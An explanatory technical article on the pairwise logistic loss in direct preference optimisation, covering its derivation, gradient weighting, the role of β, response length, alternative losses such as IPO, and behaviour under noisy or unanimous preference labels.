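# The pairwise logistic loss in direct preference optimisation: its gradient and its response to noisy preference data

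## What is the pairwise logistic loss, and what does it compare?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, on human comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with high scores. DPO replaces both stages with one round of ordinary supervised training on the comparisons, which minimises the pairwise logistic loss. In the original test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning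 algorithm.

According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers of leading models still use DPO and its relatives extensively because they are simple, even though reinforcement learning did slightly better in several comparisons. DPO is usually one of several stages of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on general text. For example, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, trained a small mathematics model on a larger model's solutions, then with DPO for one epoch, and then with reinforcement learning.

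### The pair and the two models

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the chosen response y_w, which the label marks as better, and the rejected response y_l. (The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".) For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset of 170,000 conversations labelled by human judgement. Prignano and colleagues used pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one, so the labels depend on model size and not on an assessment of the text. Both kinds of label can be wrong, and the standard loss does not account for such errors.

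DPO uses two copies of the language model. The policy, π, is the copy being trained; the word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy, normally of the policy before DPO began. If the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and freeze it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data.

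A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

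These sums are usually large negative numbers. A 50-token response with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, or a probability of about 0.3 each, has a total log-probability of −60, which is a probability of roughly 10⁻²⁶. The model is very unlikely to generate that exact text, but the logarithm is easy to compute and compare.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label records only which response won. To learn anything about quality from it, one needs a rule that connects quality to winning, and DPO takes the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that y₁ beats y₂ with probability

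exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a probability of σ(0) = 0.5 of being preferred. A reward advantage of 1 raises that probability to about 0.73, and an advantage of 2 raises it to about 0.88. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the two responses' probabilities add up to one.

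The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change any preference probability, and the derivation below relies on this. Depending only on the difference is also a substantive assumption about the people or models doing the judging. If response A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time, because the reward differences add. No choice of rewards can fit judges who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

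### From a reward to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective that RLHF already uses. Given some reward function, find the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

(average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could shift towards odd texts on which the reward is unreliable, or concentrate on one high-scoring answer.

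This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they merge into one average, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Now write r/β as log exp(r/β) and move it into the denominator of the first logarithm. The denominator becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that. The sum is the partition function Z(x), the total of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. After this repair the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence between π and a new distribution, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions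 coincide. The best policy is therefore that new distribution itself:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-reward responses, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the shift multiplies the odds of the better one over the other by e (about 2.7) when β = 1, and by e¹⁰ (about 22,000) when β = 0.1.

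The formula is hard to use as it stands, since Z(x) runs over every response the model could possibly write. But one can also read it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The reward is now written in terms of its own optimal policy, plus a term, β log Z(x), that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts the reward of the rejected response from the reward of the chosen one. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. The probability that y_w beats y_l therefore depends only on four log-probabilities, and the intractable sum Z(x) no longer has to be computed.

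What remains is ordinary statistics. The optimal policy is unknown, so put the trainable policy π in its place and adjust its parameters until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising, on average over the dataset, the negative logarithm of the probability of each label:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = βh and

h = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

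Each of the two logarithms in h is a log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. Their difference, h, is called the log-ratio difference. Multiplying a log-ratio by β gives the implicit reward of that response, and the margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The pairwise logistic loss is named after logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification that uses the same loss function, −log σ(m).

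The derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed architecture and learns from a finite set of pairs, so the closed form describes an ideal solution rather than any particular trained model.

### Is DPO reward-free?

DPO training fits a reward of the form β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is "reward-free" only in the sense that it doesn't train a separate reward model. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the web version of his chapter on the subject, regards the "reward-free" description as a common misunderstanding and insists that DPO is "learning a reward model at its core".

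Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward of this form is no less flexible than a free-standing one, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards imply the same Bradley–Terry preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one with the DPO form, namely r(x, y) − β log Z(x), so using only rewards of that form loses nothing that could be learned from comparisons.

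Implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts, because they omit the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. For example, an answer about tax law with an implicit reward of 0.5 is not necessarily better than an answer about astronomy with an implicit reward of 0.2.

A pipeline that uses DPO can still include a separate reward model. Mistral AI's recipe in *Ministral 3* (2026) uses an online variant of DPO, in which the current policy generates two responses to each prompt and a separately trained reward model ranks them. A modified DPO loss then fits the policy's implicit reward to those rankings.

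### A worked example

Let β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments (they used 0.5 for summarisation). Suppose that partway through training the two models give one preference pair the following log-probabilities.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −60 | −58 |
| Policy | −58 | −66 |
| Log-ratio | +2 | −8 |
| Implicit reward | +0.2 | −0.8 |

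The log-ratio difference is h = 2 − (−8) = 10 and the margin is m = 0.1 × 10 = 1. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's implicit rewards imply a 73% probability for the recorded label. When training started, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, or 0.693. Every pair starts at that loss, regardless of how probable its responses are.

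Grouping the four numbers by model, as Lambert does in the code, gives the same h. The policy's log-probability for the chosen response is 8 higher than for the rejected one. The reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, so its gap is −2. Subtracting the reference model's gap from the policy's again gives 10. The loss therefore compares the policy's gap between the two responses with the gap before training.

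The margin can therefore be positive even when the policy is more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one. If the policy's log-probabilities were −59.5 for the chosen response and −58.5 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be +0.5 and −0.5 and the margin +0.1. The implicit reward would rank the pair correctly, but the rejected response would still be e (about 2.7) times as probable as the chosen one.

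Computing the loss takes little computation by the standards of RLHF, because training generates no new text and each pair needs only one pass through each model to obtain the log-probabilities. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities can be computed and saved before training, which according to Lambert halves peak memory use.

The standard loss sums log-ratios over all the tokens of a response, so a longer response can build up a larger total. Prignano and colleagues divide each sum by the number of tokens, so that the preference signal doesn't favour shorter or longer responses, and set β = 5. This value isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.1, because one multiplies averages and the other multiplies sums. If both responses in the example had 50 tokens, the averaged log-ratios would be +0.04 and −0.16, their difference 0.2, and the margin 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same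 as with sums and β = 0.1. For responses of 5,000 tokens, β = 5 on averages corresponds to only 0.001 on sums. Averaging in effect makes β depend on length, so the derivation above, which assumes a fixed β, doesn't apply exactly to the averaged loss.

The example also shows how little can be inferred about the individual probabilities from the margin. With the reference model's values held at −60 and −58, the following policies all have h = 10, m = 1 and a loss of 0.313.

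| Policy, chosen | Policy, rejected | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | −58 | +10 | 0 |
| −58 | −66 | +2 | −8 |
| −60 | −68 | 0 | −10 |
| −65 | −73 | −5 | −15 |

In the first row, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times more probable and the rejected response's probability has not changed. In the last row, both have become less probable, the chosen one by a factor of about 150. Adding the same positive or negative amount to both log-ratios would leave the loss on this pair at 0.313, as long as the results remained valid probabilities.

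## How does the reward margin set the size of the gradient?

The four policies in the last table have the same margin (1), the same loss (0.313) and the same gradient weight, which determines how strongly this pair changes the model. The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each network parameter. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters, so a pair with a larger gradient has more influence on the next update.

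### The derivative, step by step

Start with the loss as a function of the margin alone. The derivative of the logistic function is σ′(m) = σ(m)σ(−m), and the derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument. Together they give

d/dm [−log σ(m)] = −σ(m)σ(−m) / σ(m) = −σ(−m).

The margin in turn depends on the network's parameters through m = βh. The reference model's two log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the derivative. Writing ∇ for the slopes with respect to all the parameters,

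∇m = β[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two results:

∇loss = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

Training subtracts this gradient, so the minus sign cancels and the parameters move in the direction of the bracketed vector, which has one entry per parameter. This direction widens the gap between the two log-probabilities but does not necessarily make the chosen response more probable. The factor in front, βσ(−m), is a single positive number, and σ(−m) is the gradient weight.

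| Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Curvature σ(m)σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The weight is the probability of the opposite label under the policy's implicit rewards. In the worked example, the recorded label has a probability of 73%, so the weight is σ(−1) = 0.269. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives a factor of 0.0269, down from 0.05 at the start of training.

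Every pair starts at a margin of zero, so its weight is 0.5. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, in a simplified model of DPO where log-ratio differences are linear in the parameters. The first update in this model is β/2 times the average direction of the pairs, so two datasets produce different first updates only if their average directions differ. The weights then spread out asymmetrically. The weight of a pair that the policy orders wrongly can at most double, since σ(−m) never exceeds 1, whereas the weight of a correctly ordered pair can fall almost to zero.

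Two papers contain errors in this formula. Rafailov and colleagues state it correctly in their main text, but their appendix swaps the two responses inside σ, which would give the largest weights to the pairs that the policy already orders best. *Group Orthogonalized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the size of the slope as βσ(m)(1 − σ(m)). That expression is proportional to the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and would wrongly imply that a pair at m = −4 has almost no influence.

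### β as a gradient scale

The scalar factor in the gradient is βσ(−βh), where h is the log-ratio difference. The β in front scales every gradient, and the β inside σ controls how quickly the factor falls as h grows.

| h | βσ(−βh) for β = 0.1 | βσ(−βh) for β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.088 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

At h = 0, the larger β gives a gradient five times as large as the smaller β does. The two gradients are equal at about h = 5, and by h = 20 the smaller β gives a gradient about 500 times as large.

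These two roles cause much of the confusion about β. As a penalty coefficient, a larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same gradient formula but the opposite advice, that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and a small β keeps it near the reference. This is right for the first few steps but wrong later, because the policy reaches a margin of 2 at h = 4 when β = 0.5 and only at h = 20 when β = 0.1.

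*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) measured the front factor directly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at four values of β between 0.0005 and 0.01, using plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the gradient. The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. The final KL divergence from the reference model neither rose nor fell steadily with β. The policy hardly moved at the smallest β, and the divergence was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token, before falling to 0.54 at β = 0.01.

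Kruzhilov proposes a threshold, τ, below which the gradient is too weak to make progress before noise or the end of training prevents it. The factor that scales the gradient starts at β/2, so if β/2 is below τ, the policy stays close to the reference. The estimate of τ, about 0.0006, comes from the same experiments it is meant to explain, so the curve's agreement with the data is not an independent test. Even without the threshold, the measurements are hard to reconcile with the view that β is purely a penalty, since a weaker penalty should not leave the policy where it began.

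These values of β are far below the usual 0.1, and few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW divide each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor like the β in front of the gradient. Kruzhilov found that AdamW partly hid the effect, although it reappeared at very small β. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which makes a similar adjustment. Such adjustments do not remove the differences in weight between pairs in the same batch, which depend on the β inside σ.

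At more ordinary values of β, the penalty interpretation fits the results better. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models with DPO's loss for 20,000 steps. With β = 0.01, the policy easily drifted far from its starting point and its summaries got worse. With β = 100, it stayed too close to its starting point to reach the best performance.

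The two roles of β also make loss curves hard to compare. A loss of 0.313 corresponds to h = 10 when β = 0.1 but only h = 2 when β = 0.5. Kruzhilov found runs with almost identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

### Why response length matters

The remaining factor in the gradient's size is the magnitude of the bracket. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) rewrites ∇log π as ∇π/π and concludes that updates are stronger for responses that already have a low probability. The effect is limited, because ∇π usually shrinks along with π. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token has probability π, the slope of log π with respect to that token's own score is 1 − π, which is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.99 for one with probability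 0.01. The slope is therefore larger for less probable tokens, but it cannot exceed 1, however small π becomes.

Response length also affects the size of the gradient, and its effect has no fixed upper limit. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a 500-token response has ten times as many terms as a 50-token one. The total need not be ten times as large, because the terms can partly cancel, but longer responses tend to have larger gradients at the start of training.

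Their weight also tends to fall sooner. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in the rejected response by the same amount.

| Tokens in each response | h | m | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.450 |
| 500 | 20 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 0.018 |

The change in probability per token is the same in all three rows, about 2%. The shortest pair's weight is still close to its starting value, while the longest pair's weight has fallen almost to zero.

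Unequal response lengths also affect the weight, even when every token's log-probability changes by the same amount. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, a fall of 0.01 per token gives log-ratios of −2 and −0.5. The margin becomes −0.15 and the weight rises to 0.537. With the lengths reversed, the same fall would give a margin of +0.15 and a weight of 0.463.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes this dependence from the margin. *ξ-DPO* (2026) gives the derivative of a loss of this kind, which compares average log-probabilities without a reference model and subtracts a constant γ from the margin. If Δ is the difference between the averages, the factor is β[1 − σ(βΔ − γ)]. It has the same shape as DPO's, and raising β again strengthens the updates on wrongly ordered pairs and makes those on well-ordered pairs fade faster.

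### Weights and margins during training

The formula gives the weight at each margin but not how quickly a pair moves down the table. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) approximates this with a differential equation in which h grows at the rate βσ(−βh). In effect the equation assumes that the bracket keeps a constant size and that pairs do not affect one another. Starting from zero, its solution satisfies

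m + e^m − 1 = β²t,

where t is training time. The margin reaches 2 when β²t is 8.4 and reaches 4 when β²t is 57.6, so the second stretch takes nearly six times as long as the first. Growth slows sharply but never quite stops.

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the weight σ(−m) while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two subsets of Anthropic's dialogue data. The weight stayed relatively high early in training, then fell and settled at a lower level. Different values of β produced markedly different curves.

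In a second set of their measurements, the average curvature for ordinary DPO, σ(m)σ(−m), was 0.24993 over the first 83 steps and 0.23724 over the remainder. If every pair had the same positive margin, the later figure would correspond to a weight of about 0.39, roughly a fifth below the starting value. Over the same two periods, however, the average size of the gradient rose from about 30 to 90. A falling weight cannot explain that rise, so either the bracket grew, or the gradients of different pairs began to point in more similar directions and cancelled less when averaged. The updates therefore do not necessarily get smaller as the weight falls.

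Qu and colleagues then tried to stop the weight from falling. Their method adjusts β after each step to keep the batch's average margin near a target, lowering β when the margin is too high. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges pairs of answers, the win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 19.2% to 22.7% for the Llama model and from 17.2% to 22.1% for a Qwen model of similar size. Predetermined schedules for β reached at most 20.3%.

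It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the higher weight. At h = 20, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.269, but the full factor βσ(−βh) rises only from 0.0119 to 0.0134. A lower β also changes how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. In the later period, the average gradient was smaller under the method than under ordinary DPO (73 against 90).

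The weight does not always decline steeply. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures DPO's weight over the first 4,500 training examples for four model architectures and two datasets. The weight fell substantially in some of these eight set-ups and only a little in others. A small weight also does not show that the implicit rewards of both responses moved in the right direction. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training in which the margin keeps rising while the chosen response's implicit reward falls.

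### What happens without the weight

If the weight were constant, each pair would push equally hard at every margin. Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of the loss

log π(y_l | x) − log π(y_w | x).

Rafailov and colleagues tried something very close to it, a baseline they called "unlikelihood". It maximises the log-probability of the chosen response and minimises that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second part. They included it in a small experiment on the sentiment of film reviews but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output there was "generally meaningless". An appendix table shows two of its attempts at summarising Reddit posts. Both contain a recognisable word or phrase, followed by little except the word "when" repeated many times.

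Rafailov and colleagues take these samples as evidence that the weight matters, and attribute the collapse to unconstrained minimisation of the rejected responses' probability. This mechanism is plausible because the unweighted loss has no minimum. It keeps decreasing as log π(y_l | x) falls, and its derivative with respect to log π(y_l | x) never shrinks. But two samples cannot show how often the collapse happens, or whether the model wrote sensible summaries earlier in training.

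The baseline also removes the reference model's influence after the first step, because the reference model's log-probabilities drop out of the bracket and affect DPO's gradient only through the weight. DPO therefore differs from the baseline both in using the reference model throughout training and in reducing the weight as the margin grows. The comparison supports the view that the weight has to shrink at some point, but it provides little evidence about whether it should follow the logistic curve.

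Unweighted training may not always be so destructive. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled DPO loss that removes the β in front of the gradient. As the remaining β approaches zero, the weight becomes the same at every margin. Kruzhilov describes this limit as useful but less regularised (the model is freer to drift from the reference model) and doesn't recommend it as a default replacement for DPO. A constant weight may do no harm if the learning rate is small enough or training stops early enough, but the Reddit samples do not test this.

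### Other losses on the same margin

The logistic loss is one of several that make the size of the gradient depend on the margin. Tang and colleagues replace −log σ(m) with other standard losses for binary classification. Their framework covers convex losses, whose slope never decreases as the margin grows. A pair's weight in the gradient is minus this slope, so the weight never increases with the margin. They also require the slope to be negative at m = 0, so that training starts by increasing the margin.

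The table below compares four of these losses. Multiplying a loss by a constant acts like changing the learning rate, so each weight is shown relative to its value at m = 0. The existing methods SLiC and IPO use the hinge and squared losses, respectively.

| Loss | Formula | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
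| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 54.6 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

As the margin m grows above zero, the logistic and exponential weights shrink but never reach zero. The hinge weight is constant up to m = 1 and then drops to zero. The squared loss is smallest at m = 1, where its weight changes sign, so training reduces the margin when it exceeds 1.

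The losses differ at least as much at negative margins. Under the exponential loss, one pair at m = −4 has as much weight as about 55 pairs at m = 0, while under the logistic loss it has as much as about two. This difference matters if the margin is negative because the label is wrong. The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^m)², isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses. Its weight peaks at about m = −0.7 and declines as the margin falls further. Some noise-tolerant losses are designed to have this shape.

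The losses are more alike near m = 0 than the table suggests, because a smooth loss f is approximately f(0) + f′(0)m + f″(0)m²/2 there, which is a squared loss up to constants. The first-order term increases the margin, and the second-order term limits the increase. Tang and colleagues measure the strength of this limit by the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs a β twice as large to limit the margin equally near the start of training.

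They tested these predictions on summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The best win rates were similar, but they occurred at different values of β. The squared loss and a truncated version of it, whose gradient is zero past the target instead of reversing, did best at about β = 1, and most of the others did best nearer 10. The ratio at m = 0 cannot fully explain this difference, because the exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss but did best at the higher β. The exponential loss's weight stays positive at large margins, where the squared loss would already be reducing the margin.

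In a second comparison, Tang and colleagues had a PaLM-2 model judge 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, with the best results at β between 0.1 and 1, and the choice of β seemed to matter more than the choice of loss. Both tests used summarisation, so they don't show whether the shape of the weight would matter more on data with many wrong labels, given that the losses weight large negative margins very differently.

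## Where does the loss stop pushing the two responses apart?

The logistic weight is positive at every margin, so a label on its own always pushes the two responses further apart. Training can settle at a finite margin only if something pushes the other way. The simplest case is a pair on which the judges disagree, because their labels push in opposite directions.

### The best margin for one pair

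Suppose many judges compare the same two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a fraction p of them prefer y₁. Let m be the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. A judge who prefers y₁ contributes a loss of −log σ(m) and a judge who prefers y₂ contributes −log σ(−m), so the average loss is

L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m).

The first term has the derivative −pσ(−m) and the second has (1 − p)σ(m). Since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m), their sum simplifies to

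L′(m) = σ(m) − p.

The slope is negative while σ(m) is below p and positive once it is above, so the loss has a single minimum, at

m* = log[p / (1 − p)].

The loss stops pushing the two responses apart when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference. For p = 0.9, this is log 9, or 2.20. At that margin, 90 out of every 100 labels push the responses apart with a weight of 0.1 each, and the other 10 push them together with a weight of 0.9 each, so both sides total 9 and cancel.

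*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that a rule for assigning margins to pairs minimises the expected logistic loss only if it gives every pair its log-odds, which are infinite when p is 0 or 1. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same optimum for DPO and notes that labelling errors move it, because the observed preference probability q then replaces p.

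The policy cannot always reach the optimum on every pair at once. For three responses A, B and C to the same prompt, the margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Suppose 73% of judges prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C and A to C. The log-odds are then about 1 for all three pairs, so the margins cannot match them all. If the pairs count equally, the loss is lowest at margins of about 0.68, 0.68 and 1.37, which imply preferences of 66%, 66% and 80%. The judges rank the responses consistently but still do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding the log-odds around triangles of responses, and show that a larger network does not remove the error it causes.

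### β and the endpoint

The optimal margin does not depend on β, but the policy's distance from the reference model does. Since m = βh, the optimal log-ratio difference is

h* = log[p / (1 − p)] / β.

The odds of y₁ over y₂ change by a factor of e^(h*) relative to the reference model. For p = 0.9 this gives:

| β | h* | Change in the odds of y₁ over y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion |
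| 0.5 | 4.4 | 9², or 81 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 9 |

A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With β = 0.5, a policy that starts out equally likely to produce either response ends up 81 times as likely to produce y₁ as y₂, although one judge in ten prefers y₂. With β = 0.1, it almost never produces y₂ rather than y₁.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective has the same implication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the opposite advice, which is wrong about the endpoint.

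β also contains an assumption about the judges. Kruzhilov writes it as λ/s, where λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty and s is the noise scale of the annotators, which the standard derivation sets to 1. If s is 2, a reward difference has to be twice as large to produce the same 90% agreement. Someone who wants the same penalty λ should then halve β, which doubles h*. A given β can therefore stand for a weak penalty with consistent judges or a stronger penalty with inconsistent ones.

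### Pairs with a single label

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair. The fraction of recorded labels that favour the chosen response is then 1, however the judges as a group would have voted, and the loss on that pair is −log σ(m). This falls towards zero as m grows but never reaches it, so no finite margin is optimal. The weight shrinks slowly as the policy separates the two responses. With β = 0.1, it drops to 0.01 at h = 46 and to 0.001 at h = 69.

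Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty no longer constrains the policy when y₁ always beats y₂. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite reward difference. Dividing that difference by β, the coefficient that should control how far the policy may move, still gives infinity, so the optimal policy gives y₂ a probability of zero for every value of β.

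This can happen even when the true preference is not unanimous, because a few labels may all agree by chance. In their example, 80% of people prefer y₁, so three independent labels will all favour y₁ with a probability of 51%. With only one label, one of the responses always wins 100% of the recorded comparisons.

RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss, so its optimal rewards are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the second stage receives finite rewards. If the reward model learns a difference of 3 between the two responses, the optimal policy has h = 30 at β = 0.1 and h = 6 at β = 0.5, and the penalty works as intended. DPO has no second stage in which a penalty could act on a finite reward.

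They illustrate the problem with a policy that has only three possible responses, a, b and c, and a dataset in which a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO assigned a probability of nearly 1 to a at every β they tried. A further run was meant to show that DPO drives the probability of a response with no recorded wins to zero. But the dataset printed for that run contains only "a beats b" and "b beats a". DPO's loss on those pairs does not depend on c's score, so the reported result cannot follow from that dataset. The claim holds for a response that appears in the data and always loses.

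### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO and RLHF in effect maximise the average log-odds of beating a comparison response, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.3% increases them by nearly as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1.

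The derivation follows DPO's at first. Let w(y) be the probability that response y beats a response drawn at random from the distribution μ that produced the data. With w as the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β), so for any two responses

h = [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] / β.

IPO trains the policy to satisfy this equation by least squares. The win probabilities are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that one can replace their difference with a single label, 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost, without changing the minimum. Each recorded comparison then counts in both orders. With the chosen response first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the rejected response first it is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

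½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant,

and (h − 1/(2β))² is the IPO loss. The target is h = 5 for β = 0.1 and h = 1 for β = 0.5. (The version in the previous section's comparison of losses, (m − 1)², puts the target twice as far away, at h = 1/β.)

The published algorithm multiplies the square by β, so the force that widens the gap is 1 − 2βh. It starts at 1 for any β, falls linearly to zero at the target, and then becomes negative. In the earlier worked example, β = 0.1 and h = 10. DPO would keep widening that pair's gap with a weight of 0.269, but IPO would narrow it with a force of 1, equal in size to the force that widened it at the start.

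When judges disagree about a pair, minimising the squared loss over both kinds of label gives h = (2p − 1)/(2β). For β = 0.1 the two losses have these endpoints:

| p | DPO endpoint, h | IPO endpoint, h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 22.0 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | none | 5 |

IPO's endpoint is bounded and hardly changes between 90% and 100% agreement. It is also much closer to the reference model than DPO's at every level of disagreement, by a factor of about four even at p = 0.6. The same β therefore constrains the model more tightly under IPO than under DPO, which affects any comparison of the two methods at equal β.

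On the three-response dataset, with a reference model that gives each response equal probability, the squared loss is lowest when response a has a probability of about 45% for β = 1 and about 96% for β = 0.1. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' runs, IPO also stayed close to the reference when β was large.

Their proof requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption fails when a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one, as in the dataset Prignano and colleagues used. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the preference probabilities, the reference model and the sampling distribution. Changing how developers sample the pairs can therefore change the policy even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

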